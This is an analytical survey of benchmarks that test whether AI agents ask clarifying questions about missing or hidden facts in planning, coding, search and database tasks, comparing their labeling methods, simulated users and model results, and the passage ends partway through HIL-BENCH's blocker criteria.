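In the dial-a-ride task, an agent plans rides for two vehicles. The recorded deadline for vehicle 1's return is 11:40, but the operator knows that today it is 10:00. The shortest plan under the recorded deadline brings the vehicle back after 10:00, so its loss is 0 if the records are right and 1 if they are wrong. The shortest plan that meets the 10:00 deadline has a loss of 0 if the deadline has changed and 0.353 if it hasn't, because it is then 35.3% longer than necessary. The second plan is safer because its worst-case loss is 0.353, compared with 1 for the first, so the fact's label is 0.353.

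The same reasoning applies whenever a fact only rules out plans and leaves the objective unchanged. The label is then the percentage by which the fact raises the lowest possible cost, capped at 100%.

### Twins and unavoidable costs

The operator also knows that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. The same plan is best whether or not this deadline holds, so the fact's label is 0, even though it sounds as important as the deadline for vehicle 1. Tang and colleagues use the word "twin" for a fact that has the same form as a relevant one but concerns a different object and doesn't affect the best plan. The benchmark has 95 twins. They change the same kinds of things in the problem as the other facts do, so an agent can't recognize a twin by its type.

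The model can get some idea of which facts matter by solving the problem from the records. The best plan would have vehicle 1 out after 10:00 and could have vehicle 2 back by 10:40. An earlier deadline for vehicle 1 could therefore upset the plan, while vehicle 2 has some spare time.

A fact can also have a label of 0 even when it costs the company a lot of money. In one task, the agent chooses the most profitable blend of ingredients for candy. The best possible profit at today's prices is $2,800. It would be $3,250 if glucose syrup were still at its recorded price, and $5,110 if maltose were. The new syrup price therefore costs the company $450, but the best blend is the same at either price. Once the agent knows the other facts, asking about the syrup price gains nothing, so its label is 0.

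The maltose price does change the best blend. Its label is 0.093, much less than the 45% fall in profit, because most of that fall is also unavoidable. A benchmark that valued facts by how much they changed the best possible profit would overstate the importance of both prices.

### When one fact changes the value of another

The researchers calculate each label twice. The standalone label is for an agent that knows only the records, and the conditional label is for an agent that knows every other hidden fact. In the dial-a-ride task, the two can be very different:

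| Hidden fact | Standalone label | Conditional label |
|---|---|---|
| H2: vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| S1: no ride may last longer than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
| H5: vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 (twin) | 0 | 0 |

The deadline for vehicle 1 matters a lot to an agent that knows only the records. Once the agent knows the other facts, it has to change its plan anyway, and meeting the deadline adds only 0.7% to the distance. The 25-minute ride limit has no effect alone, because one of the best plans under the records already meets it, but it adds 14.1% when the other facts hold. An agent that valued one question at a time could therefore overlook the limit.

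The two labels cover only the extremes, and most agents are somewhere in between. For example, an agent that has learned only about vehicle 1's deadline might move some rides to vehicle 2, which could make vehicle 2's deadline matter. So a twin labeled 0 at both extremes could still be worth asking about partway through a conversation.

### What changes when the probabilities are known

A minimax label is the same whether vehicle 1 has to come back early once a year or every other day. The value of information averages over the possibilities instead. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* applies it to health policies.

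Suppose the dispatcher knows that vehicle 1 has to be back early with probability p. The short plan then has an expected loss of p, and the safe plan has one of 0.353(1 − p). Asking first brings the loss to 0, so the value of the question is the smaller of these two amounts. For any fact that only rules out plans, the value is

VoI = min{p, Δ(1 − p)}.

When Δ is 0.353, the question is worth 0.01 if p is 1%, about 0.18 if p is 50%, and 0.035 if p is 90%. Its value peaks at 0.26, when p is about 26%. In general, the maximum is Δ / (1 + Δ), which is always below the label.

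Ignoring probabilities can also rank questions in the wrong order. Suppose a road closure has a label of 0.05 and happens on three mornings in ten, while a deadline has a label of 0.353 but changes on one morning in a hundred. Asking about the closure is worth 0.035, more than three times as much as asking about the deadline.

The worst-case approach has an advantage here because its labels require only the two versions of the problem, not probabilities. The task authors wrote the hidden facts, so there is no record of how often each one occurs, and they would have had to invent any probabilities.

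However, they also assume that the agent protects itself against the fact it doesn't know. An agent that had learned everything except vehicle 1's deadline could protect itself by adding 0.7% to the distance, if it thought of the possibility. If it instead chose the best plan for what it knew, vehicle 1 would come back too late and the loss would be 1. The label of 0.007 therefore greatly understates how much an agent that takes the records at face value can lose by not knowing the deadline.

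### Which facts the models asked about

Tang and colleagues tested four models, each with a simulated operator. They also gave each model all the hidden facts at the start and had it submit one plan without asking any questions. The table shows averages over the 43 tasks. "Learned" means the operator stated the fact before the first plan.

| Model | Questions per task | Loss, all facts given | Loss of first plan when asking | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
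|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 3% | 0% |

With all the facts, the models planned fairly well. When they had to ask for them, between 58% and 98% of their first plans could not be carried out. These failures account for almost all of the loss (about 0.58 of 0.60 for GPT-6.1 Sol), so the score is close to a simple failure rate and hardly reflects plans that work but cost too much.

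The difference between the two losses is a poor way to rank how well the models ask questions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has the smallest difference, 0.56, partly because it also did badly when it had all the facts. On the 17 large tasks where the solver could prove which plan was best, the model's loss was 0.59 with the facts and 1.0, the maximum, without them.

The three models that regularly asked questions learned relevant facts only slightly more often than their irrelevant twins. The operator sometimes volunteered facts, but the result is similar if we count only the facts a model asked about. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 39% of relevant facts and 27% of twins, Gemini 3.8 Flash about 36% and 31%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about 36% and 29%.

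On the 17 large tasks, the models no longer favored relevant facts. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task but learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins, and the other two models also learned slightly more of the twins. These results imply that GPT-6.1 Sol learned about 62% of the relevant facts and 42% of the twins on the other 26 tasks. It was therefore reasonably selective on small tasks but not at all on large ones, which have many more objects to ask about and the same limit of 15 messages.

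The evidence for a preference is also statistically weak. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the 95% interval is 42% to 63% for relevant facts and 30% to 53% for twins, and the intervals for the other two models overlap even more. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a difference, since both rates come from the same tasks, but Tang and colleagues don't give an interval for the difference itself. They ran each model once per task with a single random seed, so the intervals don't show how much a model's results would vary across repeated runs.

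Even a perfect agent would learn about some twins. It can use one message to ask when vehicles 1 and 2 have to be back, which gets it both the relevant fact and its twin. It also doesn't know the answer before asking. A 10:40 deadline for vehicle 2 is harmless, but a 9:00 deadline might not be, so the question could be sensible even though the answer turns out not to matter. Most labels depend only on the recorded value and the true one, while an agent deciding whether to ask has to consider every value the fact might have.

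Tang and colleagues suggest having the solver rank possible questions by regret, though they did not test this. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes a similar method for learning a user's preferences. The system finds its safest recommendation and the alternative that could beat it by the most. It then asks about the preference that could most reduce the possible regret of choosing the first over the second. This method needed few questions in several domains. A planning agent would first have to list the facts that might have changed, but it could at least find the vehicles, roads and people to ask about in the records.

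### Why only the first plan measures asking

When the operator rejects a plan, the agent learns that something is wrong, and often which part, so it can fix the plan even if it asked nothing beforehand. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, but its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after up to two revisions. The other three models began with losses between 0.60 and 0.82 and all finished between 0.42 and 0.45, so after revision the model that asked the most questions was barely distinguishable from the other two. In a real operation, a driver might already have left under the first plan before the agent could revise it.

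GPT-6.1 Sol's results show how much the benefit of revision depends on the task:

| Tasks | Questions per task | Loss, first plan | Loss, final plan | Loss, all facts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (8) | 3.3 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Medium (8) | 8.3 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Hard (8) | 4.8 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Large, best plan proved (17) | 11.2 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| Large, best plan not proved (2) | 15.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

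Tang and colleagues say that feedback helps little when the problem is too hard. That may be true of the weaker models, but GPT-6.1 Sol solved the large problems well when it had all the facts. It may instead have run out of revisions, because these tasks average 3.5 relevant facts and the agent can revise its plan only twice.

### Importance labels from annotators

*Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces OR-Clarify, a related benchmark that stops before the agent makes a plan. It has 100 optimization problems with 178 missing requirements, such as whether a courier must return to the starting point. The agent questions a simulated user until it declares that it is ready to build the mathematical model. A language model then checks which requirements the agent asked about. As in Ask2Decide, vague catch-all questions earn no credit.

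The importance labels come from human-audited annotation rather than from a solver. A requirement is P0 if omitting it can change the problem itself, P1 if omitting it can make the mathematical model incomplete or materially wrong, and P2 if it is a secondary detail. The main score is the share of problems on which the AI model asks about every P0 and P1 requirement.

These labels measure whether a fact can change the mathematical description of a problem, not whether it changes the best plan. The 25-minute ride limit adds a rule, so it could count as important even if the agent's best plan already satisfies it. The maltose price could not be a missing requirement, because OR-Clarify always shows the numerical inputs. For a single plan, these labels can reward questions whose answers don't improve it. They make more sense if a company will use the same mathematical model every day with new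 data, since a rule that doesn't affect today's plan may affect a later one.

Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored highest of the four models tested, at 58.3%. The models often stopped too soon or assumed an answer without checking. Ge and colleagues tried to fix this with InterOPT, which has a model keep a list of gaps and choose its questions from it. With multiple-choice questions, InterOPT raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 50.6% to 67.5%, but the number of questions rose from 2.4 to 10. With open questions, InterOPT scored 53.8%, and the judge found that it stopped too early in 203 of 500 runs.

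OR-Clarify can't show whether the extra questions were worthwhile, because it doesn't score a plan. It also has no twins to test whether a model asks indiscriminately. Every problem is missing at least one requirement, so a model that always asks something is never wrong to start asking.

### How people answer an agent's questions

To see how people would play the operator, Tang and colleagues ran 79 sessions with 19 participants on 22 of the smaller tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. The participants were not experts in the tasks, so the researchers gave them the hidden facts, a check of each plan, and optional hints about which fact a question concerned. The researchers compared the participants' replies with those of a default simulated operator, a language model with the facts and the answering rules in its prompt.

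The main difference between people and the default simulator was in how they replied to a wrong plan. In 43% of these replies, people rejected the plan or hinted at a problem without giving the fact that would correct it, compared with 7% for the simulator. An agent can therefore repair a plan more easily with the simulator, because the simulator's rejections usually include the missing fact.

When the agent worked with people, 32.9% of its first plans could not be carried out, compared with 48.5% when it worked with the default simulator. For final plans, the figures were 7.6% with people and 6.1% with the simulator. The simulator therefore made the agent look worse at asking questions and slightly better at recovering from a bad first plan.

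The researchers used the sessions to build CalOp, the simulated operator in the main tests. For each reply, a program first randomly picks a response type and a length, matching how often participants gave each. One call to a language model then selects the requested facts, and another writes the reply, with real replies as style examples. In 48% of its replies after a wrong plan, CalOp withheld the fact that would have corrected the plan. Across 11 measures of how operators reply, CalOp's average distance from people was about half that of the default simulator.

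Only about 1% of CalOp's answers were wrong or invented. A scripted agent that asked about every fact reached the best plan on 21 of the 22 tasks. On the other task, CalOp mentioned a football match but didn't say that the person couldn't attend because of it.

The researchers also checked that agents reached similar final plans with CalOp and with people, but the benchmark's main score depends on the first plan. In a later test with CalOp, the same agent's first plan failed on 16 of 24 tasks. Those 24 included all 22 tasks from the human study, so its first plan failed on at least 14 of those (64%), about twice the rate in the human sessions. The later test also used a different solver, additional checks on the operator's replies and only one run per task, so CalOp may not explain the difference. Still, first plans might fail less often with people than the main results suggest. The advantage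 of having all the facts is better established, because it was large with both simulated operators.

### Simulated users in other tests

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) also found that simulated users can distort results. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulators tended to give complete information early, while a real customer might give only a first name and ask for help with a return. Simulators also cooperated more than people did when the agent made a mistake. Prompting one simulator to imitate these human habits made some of its behavior more realistic but lowered its overall similarity to people.

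Simulated users make some tasks easier for an agent and may make others harder. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as a shopping agent with people in four countries. On tasks where it had failed all five times with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the US. Some improvement was likely anyway, because tasks chosen for their failures tend to go better when repeated. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated user, it succeeded 39% of the time with people.

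The reasons for failure also differed between simulated and human users. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with each and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of those with simulators, but only 24.5% of those with people. Human users more often misunderstood their instructions or followed only part of them. Simulators also represented some groups worse than others. In the US, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated results matched those of African American Vernacular English speakers less well.

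Simulated users that answer questions before the agent asks them are a particular problem for tests of question-asking. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 customer-service tasks and changed only the model playing the user. This moved the average success rate from 64.4% to 79.6%. The simulators' most common fault was giving information too early, despite instructions to wait. One began a conversation by giving its name and phone number.

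When the simulated user gave information early, the agent's success rate barely changed, but in successful conversations the agent asked 0.26 fewer questions and made 1.06 fewer tool calls on average. An agent trained with such a simulator could therefore get full reward without learning to ask, and the problem would not show in its success rate.

Checking a simulator before using it is also difficult. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, such as accepting broken work or revealing all the requirements at the start, and applied four existing sets of quality measures. Two sets detected six of the faults, one detected five and one detected none. None detected favoritism toward a particular agent, although this changed the agents' scores and rankings. The researchers' own measures detected all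 ten faults, but they designed them after seeing where the others failed. They also found that simulated users can match people on average while pursuing the wrong goal or ignoring a constraint in individual conversations. CalOp's 11 averages could also miss such errors.

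## Long work tasks with part of the instructions removed

In Ask2Decide, a solver calculates which missing facts would change the best plan. Nobody has such a solver for preparing a company's payroll or repairing a large program. Researchers can instead delete a fact from a task's instructions and test whether agents still succeed without it. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, February 2026), a paper from the AI data company Scale AI, uses this method to build a benchmark.

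The tasks came from three existing benchmarks. TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, SWE-Bench Pro uses real problems reported on the code-sharing site GitHub, and MCP-Atlas requires an agent to combine many software tools. The team kept only tasks that models could at least half complete with full instructions, so that failures after a deletion would mostly come from the missing information.

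A language model divides each task's instructions into pieces of four types: the goal (what to produce), constraints (rules and thresholds), inputs (which data to use and where to find it) and context (background knowledge such as jargon). It then gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task goes wrong if the agent uses the wrong value, and guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right one. The pieces are ranked by

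priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

The required name of an output file has a priority of 1 if the task fails under any other name and the agent can't find the name elsewhere. An input file that the agent could find by listing a folder has a priority of 0.5. The priority is a rough forecast of a question's value that leaves out probabilities and the burden of asking.

The final benchmark has 285 variants of 188 tasks, each with one or two pieces deleted. Pu and colleagues also tried replacing a piece with vague wording, such as "the file" for a file's name. On TheAgentCompany, the agent failed every run on 76% of the vague variants, compared with 63% of those with deletions. The researchers suggest that vague wording leads agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while a deletion is easier to notice. Real requests are often vague, so gaps may be easier to spot in the benchmark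 than in practice.

### Outcome-critical, divergent and benign gaps

To classify a gap, the team runs an agent three times on the shortened instructions and compares which checks each run passes. In one task from TheAgentCompany, the agent must calculate employees' earnings from an April attendance file and a list of salaries. It must save them as "april-payroll.xlsx", with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". Deleting different pieces could produce each of the three classes:

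- An outcome-critical gap makes every run fail. Without the output file's name, the agent has to invent one, and the automatic check won't find the file.
- A divergent gap lets at least one run succeed, but the runs end differently. Without the column names, one run might happen to choose "Name" and "Total Earnings" while another chooses "Employee" and "Pay".
- A benign gap leaves every run successful. Without the attendance file's name, the agent can list the folder and pick the April file, because the output file's name mentions April.

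A deletion can also turn the task into a different one. If the instructions were to find all users aged 18 to 34, deleting the ages leaves a complete request to find all users. The team uses a language model to look for such cases and discards those it finds. The final set has 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign variants.

Asking for information labeled outcome-critical may still be worth little, because the agent may fail even with the answer. On TheAgentCompany, models that could ask a user solved only 15% to 20% of the outcome-critical variants, compared with 45% to 63% of the same tasks with full instructions.

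### Why the labels depend on the agent

With only three runs, a divergent gap can be misclassified. An agent that guesses right 30% of the time has a 34% chance of failing all three, which would make the gap look outcome-critical. One that guesses right 80% of the time has a 51% chance of succeeding in all three, which would make the gap look benign.

The labels also transfer badly from one model to another. Pu and colleagues count a variant as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. On SWE-Bench Pro, without a user to ask, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved none of the 31 outcome-critical variants and all 69 of the others. The labels were apparently based on GPT-5.2's own runs, which would produce exactly this split under the definitions. Also without a user, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the same outcome-critical variants, Gemini 3 Flash 39% and Gemini 3 Pro 26%.

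A benign label can also be wrong for a model that didn't do the trial runs. Gemini 3 Flash did those runs on TheAgentCompany. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved all the complete tasks behind the 15 benign variants, but only 73% of the variants.

The labels can reasonably depend in part on the agent, because whether an unknown is idle depends on what else the agent knows. An agent that can find the April file doesn't need to ask about it. The problem is using one agent's runs to judge whether a different agent should have asked. The labels also go out of date as models improve, because a stronger agent that explores more would turn some outcome-critical gaps into benign ones.

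Checking only whether runs agree would be even less reliable. Richter and Papadakis (2026) warn in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* that a coding model's answers may agree even when the description is incomplete. LHAW's definition of benign also requires the runs to succeed, which guards against a model that makes the same wrong guess every time.

### What models gained by asking

The team then gave five models, all from late 2025, a tool for asking questions of a simulated user who knew the full instructions. The table shows the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, as published in February 2026. The last column is the gain from having a user, in percentage points, divided by the number of questions.

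| Benchmark and model | Full instructions | Gap, no user | Gap, with user | Runs with a question | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
| MCP-Atlas, Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 0.16 |
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| MCP-Atlas, Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |
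| TheAgentCompany, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.5% | 31.8% | 38.9% | 48% | 0.08 |
| TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Pro | 53.8% | 31.7% | 36.5% | 18% | 0.24 |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 | 61.5% | 33.8% | 40.3% | 87% | 0.04 |
| TheAgentCompany, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8% | 29.4% | 35.3% | 79% | 0.04 |
| TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Flash | 69.2% | 31.8% | 36.0% | 32% | 0.10 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 93.3% | 69% | 73% | 12% | 0.06 |
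| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 69% | 91% | 81% | 0.08 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.0% | 79% | 79% | 11% | 0.00 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.7% | 73% | 72% | 0% | 0.00 |

The models' instructions warned that the task might lack critical information and told them to use the tool to ask for it. Every task did lack some information, so the results don't show how often a model would ask when nothing was missing.

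On MCP-Atlas, one percentage point is one variant, so the last column has a simple meaning. Claude Opus 4.5 asked about seven questions for each additional variant it solved, and GPT-5.2 asked about 15. The paper's count of runs with questions implies totals of about 207 questions for Opus 4.5 and 484 for GPT-5.2, for gains of 31 and 32 variants. GPT-5.2 therefore asked more than twice as many questions for almost the same benefit. (The same count puts Sonnet 4.5's share of runs with a question at 56%, not 73%, and the gains per question fit the lower figure.)

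A model can also get a high gain per question by asking too rarely. If it asks only when the need is obvious, its average will be high even if it skips many other worthwhile questions. The highest figure in the table, Gemini 3 Pro's 0.24 on TheAgentCompany, reflects solving about four more of the 85 variants.

Which habit is better depends on how much of a burden a question is relative to the value of a solved task. Pu and colleagues leave that calculation to future work, but their MCP-Atlas figures allow a rough estimate. Gemini 3 Pro solved 26 more variants with about 162 questions. If the burden of a question is less than about 2% of the value of a solved task, GPT-5.2's questions have the higher net value. Above 2%, Gemini 3 Pro's do. Above about 7%, GPT-5.2 would do better to ask nothing than to ask as it did.

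Chance affects several of these comparisons. Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions on SWE-Bench Pro, yet its average score on the tasks' individual checks rose by 7 points when it had the question tool, so gains of that size can evidently occur without any answers. GPT-5.2's 22-point gain on the same benchmark is probably too high for another reason. All of it came from the outcome-critical variants, which were apparently the ones GPT-5.2 had just failed, and it would probably have solved some of them on a second try without a user.

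### A waiting supervisor and a busy executive

Pu and colleagues also tested whether a model asks less when the user's time is more valuable. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the MCP-Atlas variants with one of three descriptions of the user added to its instructions. The user was a supervisor sitting with the agent and waiting to answer questions, someone working on other tasks but available, or a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Gain here means the increase in the average score on the tasks' checks.

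| User | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from asking (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Available, with other work | 241 | 23.8 |
| Waiting supervisor | 266 | 25.6 |

Additional questions helped less and less. With the executive, each question added 0.13 points on average. The 62 further questions with no description added about 0.11 each, and the 80 after that, with the supervisor, added about 0.03 each. Differences of two or three points could be chance, but the pattern is consistent with the model asking its most useful questions first. The model also took some account of the missing information itself, asking an average of 0.99 questions per run on outcome-critical variants with the supervisor and 0.22 on benign variants with the executive.

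This is limited evidence that the model weighs how burdensome an interruption is. The supervisor prompt told it not to guess, and the executive prompt told it to make reasonable assumptions about minor details, so it may just have followed instructions. A stricter test would state how burdensome an interruption is and let the model decide whether to ask. The model also dropped some useful questions for the executive, since the gain was 6.6 points lower than with no description.

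Agents seem to respond less to how much harm a mistake could do. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five setups of the coding agents OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex on incomplete instructions for deploying and running software. Cues about how much damage an action could cause only weakly affected what the agents did.

### When the answer arrives

An answer that would have saved a task at the start may be useless once most of the work is done. In May 2026, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, using 84 of the LHAW variants. They removed the question tool and supplied the missing information themselves, in messages such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

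The message arrived 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the task, measured against the number of actions the same model had needed with full instructions. For comparison, some runs had the full instructions from the start and others never got the missing piece. The main models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with DeepSeek V3.2 added on MCP-Atlas. The table again counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

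| Missing piece | Full instructions | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

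On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal lost most of its value between the 10% and 30% points. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point comes after the first or second action. If the agent has already built its output in the wrong format, it must discard that work. An answer about an input was less valuable at the start but lost its value more gradually. The researchers suggest that agents can partly make up for a missing input by exploring, such as by searching a database for the right table.

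Removing constraints made no measurable difference on MCP-Atlas, because models solved only 12% of those tasks even with full instructions. Removing context was tested on very few variants, and the results show no clear pattern.

Gulati and colleagues explain the decline by the agent's commitment, C(t), the share of its actions up to time t that depend on the missing fact. They propose the limit

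VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(t)).

This reflects the idea that finished work is hard to change, but it is too strict if taken literally. If the agent's first action depends on the missing fact, C is 1 and the limit is 0, even though an agent that has taken one action can usually start again.

The paper's abstract also overstates the danger of asking late when it says that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. On SWE-Bench Pro, answers about goals, inputs and constraints at the 70% and 90% points led to success rates of 68% to 81%, compared with 46% to 63% without them. The clearest case of harm is on MCP-Atlas, where the success rate was 25% when the agent received an answer about inputs at the 90% point and 33% when it received none, a difference of about two out of 28 combinations of variant and model.

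The goal row on MCP-Atlas covers only 18 such combinations, so the drop from 78% to 50% is from 14 combinations to 9. The messages may also have worked as reminders. When the missing detail was an input, models on SWE-Bench Pro did better if it arrived at the 10% point than if it was in the instructions from the start.

To see when models ask questions unprompted, the researchers ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany with the question tool restored. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, with its first question 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at the halfway point on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers conclude that none of the models asks at the best time. That may be right, but the steep curve for goals comes from MCP-Atlas. On TheAgentCompany, the timing of an answer about the goal had no reliable effect, because models solved so few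 tasks even with full instructions (20% when the goal was the missing piece).

The rates of asking also differ greatly from those in LHAW, where GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of its runs on TheAgentCompany and Sonnet 4.5 in 79%. Both studies warned the models that information might be missing. The studies used different selections of tasks and may have differed in other ways, so neither set of rates establishes a fixed trait of a model.

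### Searching for what only the user knows

Exploring first can make it unnecessary to ask the user a question, but only if the answer is somewhere the agent can look. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, June 2026) introduced DiscoBench, a test of agents that answer complicated questions through repeated web searches. It has 211 questions, mainly in Chinese, with 463 points at which the agent needs clarification from the user.

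One question describes a game by the studio Pathea that "won an award", then asks about the company that published an earlier game in the series. Two Pathea games fit the description, *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. The agent can confirm by searching that both won awards, but not which one the user means. If it picks the wrong game, it can still find a publisher and continue, with no sign of the mistake. A simulated user will name the award if the agent asks.

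Tao and colleagues sorted the agents' behavior at 146 unclear points that nine models all reached:

| What the agent did | Average share of points passed |
|---|---|
| Guessed after at most three searches | 56.5% |
| Guessed after more than three searches | 51.9% |
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |

The researchers emphasize that eight of the nine models did worse when they searched a lot before guessing than when they guessed early. However, the agents chose how much to search. They probably searched more at the harder points, which could explain a gap of 4.6 percentage points even if the extra searches did no harm. The threshold of three searches was also the median among correct guesses, so it depended on the results.

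The advantage of asking is far larger and appears in every model. Some of it comes from the test's design, because the user's clue always reveals what the user meant. Still, models that guessed succeeded a little over half the time, roughly what picking at random between two candidates would give, so their extra searches evidently did little to identify the user's meaning.

The agents also asked infrequently, searching and then asking at between 23% (Tencent's Hunyuan 3.0) and 55% (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro) of these points. On the full set of questions, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest accuracy at 43.1%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 40.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 39.8%. When the researchers removed the ambiguity, Doubao's accuracy rose to 71.4% and Gemini's to 81.0%.

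Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max asked only about 15 questions in the whole test and had the lowest accuracy, 12.3%. Nearly 95% of its questions were the right ones, so its main problem was recognizing when to ask. Warning the models about possible ambiguity helped them notice it, but raised the average accuracy of ten models only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

Doubao asked the right question at 47% of unclear points with high reasoning effort, up from 37% with medium effort. By contrast, the smaller models that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested asked fewer questions as they reasoned more. The effect of reasoning may depend on the model or the task. In DiscoBench, a model that works through the evidence can find that two candidates fit, which gives it a reason to ask.

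### A separate agent to look for gaps

An agent busy repairing code may not consider whether its instructions are complete. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) gave this job to a second agent, which watches the work for missing information while the main agent explores and edits the code. They tested the pair on a version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub problems, with details removed from the problem descriptions.

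In results from March 2026, the pair of agents solved 69.4% of the problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask. The pair's score is close to the 70.8% that Edwards and Schuster report for an agent with the full description. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article summarizing the paper's June revision, reports that an agent with the shortened description and nobody to ask solved 54.8%.

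The pair seems to have chosen well when to ask, judging by the article's other figures. It asked nothing on 156 of the 500 problems and solved 120 of them, while the agent with nobody to ask solved 121. On the other 344, the pair asked about three questions per problem and solved 66%, compared with about 44% for the agent with nobody to ask, as inferred from that agent's overall score. All the benefit came from the problems on which the pair asked, although asking might also have helped it solve some of the 36 it failed without asking.

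Separating the two jobs did not prevent over-asking. With Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, the pair also solved 69.4% of the problems, but it asked questions on 87% of all the problems, averaging 8.7 questions on each of those. It asked about 3,800 questions in total, compared with about 1,050 for Sonnet 4.5.

The split also changed when the agents asked questions. With Sonnet 4.5, the pair asked 85% of its questions in the early and middle parts of the work, while the single agent asked 44% late. Earlier questions may explain some of the gain, but a second agent also adds computation, and these comparisons do not separate the two effects.

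The method did less well in a later comparison on other coding tasks. *CONTRA* (October 2026) reports that the earlier method often missed necessary questions because it still relies on a model to judge whether to ask. CONTRA first searches broadly for possible questions and then filters them. With both methods limited to five questions, CONTRA struck a better balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

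## Coding and database tasks with hidden blockers

Pu and colleagues removed facts from the written instructions, so an agent could in principle notice the gaps before starting work. Other gaps appear only during the work. For example, an analyst asked to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database might expect one of the tables to show which stops were quick, and discover only after looking that nobody has defined the term.

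*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), tests whether agents notice gaps like this and ask about them. Scale AI released the benchmark in April 2026. Half of its 300 tasks are software problems from SWE-Bench Pro, and the other half come from BIRD, a benchmark in which a model turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases.

### What counts as a blocker

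Annotators rewrote each task to include three to five blockers, which are problems in the instructions or files that the agent can't resolve without asking. There are 1,131 in total, of three types:

| Type | Share | Software example | Database example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | Users of an old interface must get a warning, but its wording is unspecified | The query must find "overcrowded" schools, a term with no definition |
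| Ambiguous request | 36% | The code must record figures after a scan, but it is unclear which ones | A "dominance rating" could mean any of several columns |
| Contradictory information | 22% | One line favors keeping the source in a referral link, another favors stripping it | Patients must be both middle-aged and geriatric |

Each blocker has to meet seven criteria:

- It could plausibly arise in real work.
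- A solution that ignores it is wrong or unusable.
- It has one exact answer.
- The agent can't find the answer by guessing or by trying many values.
- The answer doesn't reveal the answer to any other blocker.
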